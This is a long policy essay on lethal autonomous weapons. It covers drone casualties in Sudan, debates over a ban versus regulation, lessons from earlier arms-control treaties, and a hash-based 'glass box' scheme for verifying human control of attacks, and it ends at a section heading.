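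He also conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds. This is consistent with the rest of his critique, because a terrorist's home-made weapons would be few and unreliable, while killing half a city would require something like an army's supply of weapons.

Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn responded in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also thought that history contradicted Scharre's doubts about a ban, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Scharre published a rejoinder on 1 February, but the main disagreement remained. Both sides accepted that engineers could build the weapons, so their disagreement was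 about what governments and armed groups would do.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre said that cooperating swarms would probably arrive over the next several decades. He pointed out that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not work together. His greatest concern in the interview was a "flash war" too fast for people to control, so his fear is much closer to Gubrud's than to Russell's.

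### How the assumptions have held up

Drone production has grown much as Russell expected, which shows that governments will buy small weapons in enormous numbers. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones, and Russia's strategy is to saturate Ukraine's defences with cheap ones every night. Ukraine has built drones on a similar scale, and the United States plans to.

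However, no government is known to have bought armed drones to exterminate civilians, which Scharre doubted any would do. Armies want drones mainly for use against soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure. But a government that already owned a million armed drones could turn some of them against a population by changing their software and orders, which can be done faster than building a new industry.

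Scharre and Russell were each partly right about defences. Countermeasures exist, as Scharre said and the jamming in Ukraine shows. But Russell told Crowder that defensive swarms would have to be in place almost everywhere someone might attack, and few civilian places have any protection. Drones hit Sudanese markets at least 39 times between January and June 2026, and there were 16 attacks on healthcare facilities, according to UN figures in allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). Sudan is a poor country at war. A wealthy city would have more warning and better equipment, but it is unknown whether it could stop thousands of drones arriving together.

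In the war in Sudan, governments have also failed to keep capable weapons from an armed group with a record of atrocities. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been fighting the Sudanese army since April 2023, have drones that can reach targets hundreds of kilometres away. According to The New Arab's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war*, the UN attributes to the RSF 29 strikes on power and fuel facilities between 20 October and 4 November 2026, and says that a steady supply of weapons and other outside support has helped both sides keep fighting.

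But the RSF is effectively an army, and the film is about terrorists. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* expects terrorists to take an interest in autonomous weapons but says they have so far used "swarmed" drones sparingly. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make some autonomous weapons. She may well be right, but a few of these weapons would not amount to a weapon of mass destruction.

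Scharre's doubt about coordination has held up best. Ukraine's Spiderweb attack was coordinated, but a state planned it and people operated the drones. The RSF has carried out long campaigns of separate strikes. No small group is publicly known to have launched thousands of drones at once, and autonomy would remove only such a group's need for pilots. The terrorists are therefore the least plausible part of the film's story. A government, or a force as large and well supplied as the RSF, is a more serious danger.

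### Civilian deaths from drones in Sudan

On 17 November 2026 the UN Human Rights Office published the best recent count of civilians killed by drones. It includes only deaths the office could confirm, so the true number is probably considerably higher.

| Period in 2026 | Civilians killed in Sudan | Killed by drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | More than 1,390 | About 1,110 | More than 80% |
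| July to October | About 840 | About 520 | 62% |
| January to October | At least 2,230 | More than 1,630 | 73% |

The 80% figure that KPBS gave for the year matches only the first six months. Drones killed civilians at the fastest pace early on, with at least 880 dead by the end of April, according to UN Geneva's *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026).

These deaths show what cheap drones can do to people without defences, but not that drones made the war deadlier overall. CBS News' *75 killed in Sudan displacement camp by RSF drone strike* (2025) reports that the UN recorded 3,384 civilian deaths in the first half of 2025. The total for the same months of 2026 was almost 60% lower, even though drones caused most of the deaths in that period. Part of the drop may reflect where the fighting was and which deaths the UN could confirm.

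The previous year had been much worse. In *Remarks to the Interactive Dialogue on the human rights situation*, the UN human rights chief, Türk (2026), said that killings of civilians had risen more than two and a half times in 2025. The UN had counted 4,238 civilian deaths in 2024, which suggests more than 10,000 in 2025. The conflict monitor ACLED counted at least 2,670 people killed by drones that year, including combatants, according to Gulf News' *Drone strikes now deadliest threat as Sudan war enters fourth year*. The counts are separate and incomplete, but most of the civilians who died in 2025 were probably killed by something other than drones.

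ACLED's figures also show that deaths from drones rose by 600% from 2024 to 2025 while drone attacks rose by only 81%, so deaths per attack almost quadrupled. Global Issues' *Human rights chief Türk renews call for end to spiralling Sudan war* (2026) describes a strike on a mosque in a camp for displaced people that killed 75, and successive strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogie that killed 114. People still controlled the drones, and a shortage of operators has not prevented mass killing in Sudan. The death toll seems to have depended more on what the drones hit than on how many there were.

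### Whether the warnings have come true

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the claim that some autonomous weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction. A critic replied that three years after the film *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like the ones it showed, though somebody should have been if they were as cheap and feasible as the film suggested. The critic inferred that such drones were not so easy to make, or not so useful.

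The critic added that small drones soon run out of power, that most people are indoors at any given time, and that building hundreds of thousands of purpose-built weapons would be a large industrial project, well beyond the means of a terrorist group. A defender of the post answered that the film was a warning and not a forecast, that nuclear war had not happened either, and that Turkey's Kargu drones showed how easy development had become. He also accused the critic of assuming that defences would improve and weapons would not. But he agreed that, for attacks killing more than a thousand people, a smaller state was a far greater danger than a terrorist group.

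Nine years after the film, the objection is still a good one for mass destruction, because no autonomous swarm is known to have carried out a massacre. This is stronger evidence than the absence of an accidental war between great powers, since such a war requires a rare kind of crisis, while terrorists and murderous governments have existed throughout these years. Russell says the component technologies were available by 2015, but apparently nobody has had both the desire and the ability to organise such an attack. However, states keep some weapons programmes secret, and armies have only recently begun to buy small drones by the million.

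The objection is weaker against the 2015 letter. Cheap armed drones have spread much as the letter predicted, including to a paramilitary group. The letter also predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and Russia's V2U may be such a weapon. But as far as anyone outside the armed forces can tell, the practice of letting drones choose their own victims has not spread widely.

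### Compared with nuclear and biological weapons

In a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he explains that a large enough swarm could exceed any casualty threshold for such weapons. Enough rifles could too, but they would need many more people to fire them, which is why Russell's argument depends so heavily on operators.

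The table compares a large swarm with the two weapons that people most often have in mind.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Large autonomous swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One can destroy much of a city | A contagious disease can spread far beyond the attack | Grows only with the number launched |
| Cost | Very high, with rare materials | Much lower | Low for each weapon, high for a large force |
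| Attribution | Few states have them | An attack may look like a natural outbreak | Wreckage may identify the maker but not the user |
| Defence | Very difficult once launched | Vaccines, treatment and isolation, often too late | Possible, but few civilians have any |

Kallenborn's START talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, puts drone swarms on the same scale as chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear weapons. This seems about right as an upper limit for the near future. Two atomic bombs killed more than 200,000 people in 1945, and no drone attack has killed anywhere near that many.

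Whether the attackers could be identified is harder to judge. Russell told Harter and Whittell that swarms would be "unattributable", and in the film nobody learns who sent them. In Sudan the UN has attributed many strikes to the RSF, but investigators have only two main suspects. A single attack in peacetime, with drones that anyone could buy, would be harder to trace.

Kallenborn also concludes that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. One likely reason is that an enemy with good defences might expect to survive the attack, and so would fear it less than a nuclear one. This gives governments less reason to stockpile swarms as weapons of mass destruction, which supports Scharre's view. But it would not protect a defenceless minority whose own government wants to destroy it.

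Russell prefers the comparison with biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he thought they would make the United States less secure. Powerful states benefit when mass killing stays expensive. But armies are already winning battles with armed drones, and a government that gave up autonomous weapons might expect to lose much more than Nixon did.

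### Which outcomes are credible

Drones under human control already kill thousands of people, although over months and in many separate attacks. An army that bombs markets could do the same with autonomous weapons without any technical breakthrough. Autonomous weapons could in principle also kill thousands of people in a single attack, but nobody has shown that this would work, and for now only a state or a very well-supplied armed force could plausibly attempt it.

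Attackers could plausibly destroy a targeted population mainly where they already control or besiege the place. The RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025 after an 18-month blockade, and UN investigators said that evidence of the atrocities there suggests genocide, according to The National's *UN rights chief says civilian deaths in Sudan war more than doubled* (2026). Fighters committed many of the crimes in person, including the gang rapes and abductions that UN Geneva (2026) describes. A commander with plenty of willing fighters does not need autonomous weapons, so they would be most useful to one who had too few or whose soldiers might refuse. Nobody knows how often a lack of willing killers has prevented a genocide, which makes it hard to say how much more common autonomous weapons would make genocide.

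Selecting victims by group would also be less exact than Russell implies. Software cannot observe a person's religion or ethnicity and would have to guess, so it would miss many members of the group and kill many people outside it. Kallenborn argues that swarms cannot even distinguish reliably between civilians and soldiers. Such errors might not trouble someone attempting genocide, though they would matter a great deal to an army that wanted to obey the law.

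Drone attacks alone could not credibly cause human extinction. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* finds it unlikely and lists conditions under which autonomous weapons might become a global catastrophic risk. One is that drones cost less than a dollar each, which is far below what armies pay. Another is that general AI develops slowly compared with narrower software and manufacturing, but it has advanced very quickly. Drones also cannot reproduce as a virus does, and survivors of the first attacks could hide, fight back and destroy the factories. Autonomous weapons would threaten human survival much more by helping to start a nuclear war than by killing people directly.

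If mass killing is the main worry, a ban could be much narrower than the one Gubrud wanted. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only those below a certain size. This would rule out the small weapons best suited to mass killing but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it would be better than nothing, but he feared that it would make machine killing acceptable in principle, that manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit, and that a black market would develop.

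## The case for regulation and the record of earlier weapons bans

Many lawyers and officials accept that autonomous weapons are dangerous but oppose a ban. Some think a ban would fail, and others think it would forbid weapons that could save lives. They would rather apply the existing laws of war and add limits on how armed forces use the weapons. Most of them focus on protecting civilians, which leaves open whether their proposals would also reduce the risk of war between nuclear powers.

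### Gradual automation and existing law

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that armies will automate in such small steps that nobody will be able to say when a weapon has become autonomous. In one of their examples, a small armed robot scouts ahead of troops in a town. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. Later it fires by itself and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. The army may eventually have a reason to cut the radio link, because the enemy can jam it.

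The example is realistic, but there is a fairly clear line between its first version, with a human in the loop, and its second, with a human only on the loop. A treaty could adopt that line, although it would still have to deal with soldiers who approve every attack by reflex.

Anderson and Waxman would rely instead on reviews that the laws of war already require. Before a state fields a new weapon, its lawyers must ask whether soldiers can aim it at a specific target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A weapon can pass both tests even if it selects its own targets. Each attack must also obey the rules that protect civilians. Designers could avoid the hardest judgements with a simple rule, such as preventing the weapon from firing if it detects a person within a certain distance of the target. Reviews can also stop a weapon, as when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the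 1990s.

Ford (2020), writing as a senior US State Department official, took a similar view in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*. He knew of no persuasive evidence that weapons reviews could not deal with autonomous weapons. He also thought that people's judgement in designing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control over it when it fires.

These arguments are much stronger on protecting civilians than on preventing war. Anderson and Waxman treat an attack on a submarine as one of the easier cases, because few civilians would be nearby. Ford suggests that autonomy might be defensible in combat between underwater vehicles, or in air battles between evenly matched powers. Such encounters are among the most likely to start or escalate a war between nuclear powers, yet a lawyer could review the weapons without error and still approve them. Anderson and Waxman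 list "unintended and unpredicted interactions" between autonomous systems among the dangers, but neither legal reviews nor field tests can predict them.

They also reject the argument that autonomous weapons will make governments more willing to fight by reducing their casualties. In their view, giving up safer weapons for that reason would treat soldiers and civilians as hostages to restrain their leaders. This reply is fair if the weapons only make wars less deadly, but if they also raise the chance of nuclear war, they would put those same soldiers and civilians in more danger.

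### Machines that might spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It does not panic or seek revenge, and it would not distort new information to fit its expectations, as Navy experts thought the crew of the Vincennes did. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules. He does not claim that machines can already do this, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

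Anderson and Waxman conclude that a ban could keep people from ever learning what the technology might have achieved. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they write that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains".

However, much of what Arkin hopes for does not require autonomous weapons. A remote pilot does not need to fire in self-defence either. Armies could fit an ethical governor to a piloted drone, where it would block unlawful shots but never choose a target, and a ban on autonomous weapons would still permit this. Under a ban, armies would lose the benefits Arkin hopes for mainly where a person could not stay in contact with the weapon or react in time.

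A slight increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh even large humanitarian gains. If autonomous weapons saved 10,000 civilians a year and a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, raising the annual chance of such a war by 0.01 percentage points would cancel the gain (10,000 ÷ 100 million). Nobody could measure so small a change. Conversely, if a lead in autonomous weapons deterred war even slightly, as Robert Work believed, that benefit could outweigh many accidents. Better data on how accurately robots shoot would therefore not settle the argument between Arkin and Gubrud.

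### Blurred lines and broken promises

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre focus on how hard it is to define what a ban would cover. In *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), they use the example of the homing torpedo to ask which weapons count as "killer robots". They also argue that the line between offence and defence is blurred. This matters because most proposed bans exempt defensive weapons, and an air defence battery that protects a city can also protect an invading army.

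Sauer's suggestion of exempting only systems that shoot down incoming munitions avoids part of this problem. Inspectors would have to judge only what an army's weapons could shoot at, not whether the army was attacking or defending. The rule works well for shells and missiles but is harder to apply to drones. An attack drone is a munition and a reconnaissance drone is not, but the two may look alike on radar, so a system allowed to shoot down attack drones will sometimes shoot down reconnaissance drones as well.

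Horowitz and Scharre prefer to define good human control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) gives three requirements: people make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and designers and trainers have made effective control possible. A Harpy launch might meet all three even if the commander doesn't know which radar it will hit. This standard would keep useful weapons legal, but it would not prevent a lawful attack from alarming a nuclear power.

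Other opponents fear that only law-abiding states would obey a ban. Anderson and Waxman note that an autonomous weapon is much easier to build if it doesn't have to comply with the law. They expect someone eventually to sell a weapon that attacks anyone who seems to be shooting, regardless of bystanders. Countries that had given up autonomous weapons might then lack defences that could react in time. Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls prohibition "destined to fail" because most major military powers are determined to field the weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* concludes that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban.

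Governments may well find regulation easier to accept, but a state that would cheat on a ban could also cheat on regulation. Cheating on a limit on how long a drone may search might be even harder to catch, because it is easier to tell whether a state has such drones than how long they search.

No treaty would bind armed groups, and Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban, concedes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that nobody can effectively keep the weapons from them. But a ban could make war between nuclear powers less likely even if armed groups ignored it. Armed groups also rarely build advanced weapons without help. GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* proposes rules against spreading the more sophisticated technology, including safeguards against copying software and limits on hardware transfers. States could combine these rules with a ban. The history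 of chemical weapons is mildly encouraging, because the major powers did not respond by rebuilding their stocks when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 or when Islamic State later used mustard gas.

### What regulators offer against accidental war

Some supporters of regulation address the danger of war. Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate would reduce that danger most directly. The American submersible in Leys's scenario could not have sunk a Chinese cruiser after the ceasefire if its makers had built it to shut down after three days. Governments could also keep autonomous weapons out of waters where missile submarines patrol. Both limits would make uncrewed weapons less useful, since long patrols in distant places are among their main attractions.

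Better testing would at least catch some faults before a crisis. Regulators also want people to keep control of nuclear weapons. Wallach would forbid any autonomous system that can launch them, because a more powerful weapon does more harm when it malfunctions. Such a ban would not address a conventional war that escalates, and neither do the promises that four nuclear powers have made.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. As a confidence-building measure, it would lower the risk of war by mistake without limiting weapons. The 1972 agreement governs behaviour that crews can see from another ship, so neither navy has to inspect the other's equipment. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) applies the same idea to uncrewed vessels. States could agree how these should behave near other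 ships, and how armed ones should signal before they use more force. Each side could write its own software as long as its vessels followed the agreed rules. The weakness is that a software update could change a vessel's behaviour overnight.

Arkin, Scharre and Stuart Russell, who disagree about a ban, joined several colleagues in 2019 to suggest a policy of "no first fire", under which an autonomous weapon would not begin hostilities unless a person had explicitly authorised it. This would prevent a machine from deliberately firing first, but not necessarily from doing so by mistake. If a swarm mistook sun glint for a rocket flame, as in Altmann and Sauer's example, it would respond as if it had been attacked and were allowed to fire back.

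The broadest existing measure is the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not Russia or China. Endorsing governments agree to test their systems for as long as they are in service, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. People could use an off switch in a confrontation that lasted minutes, but they would not have time to in one that lasted two seconds. The February text also included a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text did not.

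Altmann and Sauer object that codes of conduct do not reduce the strategic risk. This is largely true of the codes Anderson and Waxman wanted, which would apply the laws of war to new weapons. But the objection underestimates incident agreements, which could prevent some dangerous encounters. How much they would help depends on whether states kept to them in a crisis.

Suppose two automated forces meet 100 times. Ninety of the encounters are routine, and each has a 0.1% chance of runaway escalation. The other ten happen during a severe crisis, when each has a 1% chance.

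| Effect of the incident agreement | Total chance of runaway escalation |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Prevents all routine encounters, none in the crisis | 10% |
| Prevents all routine encounters and half of those in the crisis | 5% |

An agreement that worked perfectly in quiet times would therefore remove less than half of the risk. Altmann and Sauer are right about the other parts of the danger. Rules for encounters would not slow an arms race or reassure a government that feared for its second-strike capability.

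### What happened to earlier limits

States have tried for more than a century to restrict weapons, and five cases come up repeatedly in this debate.

| Weapon or practice | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Ban, 1995 | States have largely kept to it |
| Chemical weapons | Bans on use in 1899 and 1925, on possession in 1993 | Armies used gas in the First World War, but most states have avoided it since |
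| Antipersonnel landmines | Ban, 1997 | Most states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Limits on use, 1930 and 1936 | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Bombing of cities | Limits on use, from 1907 | Collapsed in the Second World War |

CNAS concludes from a larger set of cases that complete bans last better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and not in others. The submarine rules, for example, allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship only after putting its crew and passengers in a safe place. Captains could not follow the rules and still fight effectively, because their submarines had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could destroy them, and had no room for the people they rescued.

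The limits on bombing cities failed because of a mistake, which makes their failure more worrying for autonomous weapons. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German cities in return. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake at night, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended. If states allowed autonomous weapons to attack some targets but not others, a single machine's mistake could cause those limits to collapse too.

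This evidence favours a ban over complicated regulation, but the cases differed in the usefulness of the weapons as well as the simplicity of the rules. Submarines and bombers were extremely useful, while blinding lasers were much less so, particularly because the treaty still allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. CNAS itself considers a weapon's military value the most important factor, and there are too few cases to tell how much the simplicity of the rules added.

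Restraint in the use of poison gas is the best evidence that states will give up a useful weapon. Even the threat of gas forces enemy troops into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But this restraint has depended heavily on fear of retaliation. In the Second World War, Germany never used gas against a power that could retaliate with it. Syria's government later used it on people who had no means of responding in kind. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Countries that felt threatened would probably face similar pressure to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons if their main rivals were not part of it.

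Two Cold War treaties are closer to what Gubrud wants. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up weapons they valued because both feared the consequences of unlimited competition. The treaties' rules were complicated, but CNAS points out that only two countries had to agree to them, and that they applied to forces in peacetime, not to conduct in battle. Both treaties ended after the United States withdrew, from the first in 2002 and from the second in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

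### Six criteria for a successful limit

CNAS summarises six criteria that the legal scholar Sean Watts drew from the history of weapons law. They indicate whether states are likely to accept limits on a weapon.

States resist limits on weapons that reach otherwise inaccessible targets or could decide a war. Autonomous weapons can keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio link, and may react faster than crewed ones. Their advantage over piloted drones is still uncertain, but governments expect it to be large, which counts strongly against the prospects for a ban.

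Novelty is a criterion that gives little guidance. The record is mixed, since states tried early to regulate bombing from the air but resisted limits on submarines. Autonomous weapons are also only partly new, as the Harpy shows.

Armies are reluctant to give up weapons they already depend on. Many navies depend on automated defensive guns like Phalanx, so any realistic ban would have to exempt them. Offensive autonomous weapons still seem to be rare, which favours a ban for now, but they could spread quickly if armies installed new software on the drones they already own.

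*Medical compatibility.* States are more willing to ban weapons whose wounds ordinary military hospitals cannot treat. An autonomous drone carries the same explosives as a piloted one and causes the same wounds, so this factor makes a ban less likely.

Powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons that threaten their position, but they rarely succeed. Russell points out that great powers benefit when mass killing stays expensive, which gives them a motive to support a ban, but history suggests that this motive is not enough.

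Public disgust can make states accept limits on a weapon, as it did with landmines. The phrase "killer robots" and the film *Slaughterbots* have given autonomous weapons a terrible reputation, even though few people have seen one. This reputation is the clearest point in favour of a ban.

On balance, the criteria suggest that states will resist a ban on all autonomous weapons, mainly because the weapons are effective. Narrower bans look more promising. Small drones that hunt people are more notorious than drones that hunt ships, and the major powers probably need them less. Autonomous nuclear launch has even less appeal to a government confident it could retaliate anyway. Unfortunately, this means the weapons most likely to frighten a nuclear power, such as submarine hunters, are also among the hardest to ban.

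The criteria also barely cover weapons that states limit because they fear an arms race or a surprise attack, which is Gubrud's main concern. CNAS fills this gap by adding the risk of instability to the reasons states may want arms control, and by asking how many countries must take part. An agreement among the United States, China and Russia would cover the most dangerous rivalries, but it would not be enough to prevent mass killing, because many more countries can build or buy small drones.

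### Agreements that nobody checks

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40% had no oversight. The others let states raise concerns with each other, required them to report on themselves, or gave an independent body the right to check them. States concluded 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

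The researchers call agreements without enforcement fragile, but they counted what the agreements provide for and did not measure whether states obeyed them. Some agreements without formal inspections have worked fairly well, including the 1925 ban on using gas and the ban on blinding lasers. Wallach explains that autonomous weapons may be different because investigators can prove afterwards that an army used a blinding laser, whereas an army could easily hide that software chose a target. The lack of oversight in other treaties is therefore a worse sign for a ban on autonomous weapons than it first appears.

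Wan and colleagues recommend copying the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A group of states, frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule, agreed on a goal, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. Although the United States, Russia and China were not among the 111 states that signed, the researchers think the treaty has damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage sales to armed groups and make it shameful to let machines hunt people, but it would do very little at first about a clash between American and Chinese drones.

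### Whether a ban is simpler to agree

The submarine case counts against Gubrud's claim that a simple ban is easier to agree on than complicated rules. Britain made the very simple proposal of abolishing submarines in the 1920s and again in 1930, but other naval powers refused because they wanted submarines. They accepted detailed rules instead and then broke them. A ban is often harder to agree on than rules on use, though it may be easier to keep.

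A ban that is simple to state can also be complicated to apply. CNAS notes that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid using these weapons under any circumstances, but leave the difficult exceptions to the definitions of the weapons. Gubrud's 2015 outline had the same structure. That approach is harder for weapons still in development, because negotiators cannot foresee which technical details will matter. CNAS therefore suggests that early bans focus on a weapon's purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does.

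Wallach tries to keep a ban simple by starting from the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people. He proposes that states agree on the principle first and deal with doubtful cases later. Designated personnel would have to authorise each attack in real time. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that people could control the weapon and that someone would be accountable for it. This would give a ban a clear starting point, but it would also put the burden of proof on the major military powers, which makes them less likely to accept it.

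Proposals for regulation and for a ban can be closer than their wording suggests. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer calls for "regulation", by which he means a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He considers this necessary because he believes the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. Many weapons that Gubrud would ban could not meet this requirement.

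### An early test

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, supports a ban partly because he sees autonomous weapons as an early test of whether states can avoid an arms race in AI. If governments cannot agree to keep machines from deciding to kill, he doubts they will be able to control more powerful AI later. Agreeing on a ban would give them experience and a precedent for doing so.

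CNAS finds that arms control agreements often build on earlier ones, and thinks the landmine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible. Wallach warned that after the CCW's failure to ban landmines, a second failure on a popular cause could damage the convention's whole approach to arms control.

However, the test is not very precise. Autonomy in a drone may be a few lines of code on a cheap chip, while companies have trained the most advanced AI models in large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find and control. States might therefore fail to limit autonomous weapons and still be able to limit advanced AI. They might also ban a kind of weapon that no major power wanted, which would be poor evidence that they could give up something they did want.

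### A treaty or something less

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), Blanchard argues that governments have let the debate become a choice between a binding treaty and nothing. His research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that policymakers are privately weighing many more options. They disagree about how strict the rules should be, whether they should cover security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to seek everything at once. Some think even non-binding guidance is useful because it can influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. Others fear that a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one.

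Blanchard suggests that if states were more open about their views, they might find that they agree on more than they realise, or that their differences are too complicated to settle.

Earlier agreements give some support to both the hopes and the fears about modest steps. The 1925 ban on using gas left states free to make and store it, and they did not agree on a treaty banning possession until 1993. In 1996 CCW members adopted limits on landmines that many governments found too weak, and those governments negotiated a complete ban outside the convention the following year. The submarine rules, by contrast, did not lead to a stronger agreement.

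Some of the options can be pursued independently. For example, the United States and China could agree on how their uncrewed ships should behave when they meet, while other states negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

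## How compliance with a ban could be checked

A government would give up autonomous weapons more readily if it could tell whether its rivals had done the same. Looking at the weapons would not be enough, because a drone that waits for a person to order each attack and one that attacks by itself can have the same airframe, camera and explosives, and differ only in software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A remotely controlled vehicle that already had advanced sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software.

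Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Software has no equally reliable physical signature. Armed forces would probably refuse to let foreigners read their code, and a state could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode.

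A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) counts around 40 countries with armed drones and does not expect them to give up the drones soon.

### The glass-box scheme

Gubrud and Altmann proposed to check human control instead. A state would not have to prove that its weapons were unable to attack alone. It would have to be able to show, after any attack, that a person had ordered it. The scheme has five steps:

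1. The state records each engagement. The record includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the control console turns this record into a short code called a hash, and stores the hash with the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its design would be public. The state keeps the record itself.
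3. A second glass box, on the weapon, logs the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its code to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, make sure that the boxes work, and copy the codes.
5. If someone questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The inspectors compute its hash and compare it with the one they hold.

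The scheme relies on the fact that changing even one letter of the original produces a completely different hash, and that nobody can work back from the hash to the original. A spy who stole the inspectors' whole collection of hashes would therefore learn nothing useful about how an army fights. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of a common hash function that reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters.

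Suppose an operator sees an enemy radar truck on her screen at 14:03:05 and orders an attack at 14:03:20. The console's glass box stores the time of the order and a hash of the record, shortened here to 7F3A. The drone launches its missile at 14:03:22. Its own glass box logs the launch and stores the hash sent by the console. Months later, the enemy claims that the drone acted alone. The state produces its record of the order, and hashing it gives 7F3A again. The accusation fails because the order came two seconds before the launch and the drone was in contact with the console.

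Suppose instead that the drone chose the truck itself and fired at 14:03:22 without an order. The state could later film an officer pressing the button and label the film 14:03:20. But the film's hash, say C91E, would not be in the inspectors' collection, and the drone's box would show a launch without an order. If an officer noticed the launch and gave an order at 14:03:40, the record would be genuine and its hash would match, but it would show that the order came 18 seconds after the launch.

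A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it, not that the record was true. A state could, for example, play staged video to an operator who pressed the button on cue. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge.

Good records also protect states that are falsely accused. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI systems, builds on earlier work on tamper-evident logs, which showed that an honest participant can always refute a false accusation. This would help after a clash like the one Leys imagined, in which the machines destroyed the evidence and each government blamed the other. But it would come too late to calm the crisis, since Altmann expects states to release their records only after some months, when they no longer matter to the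 fighting.

### What the records would miss

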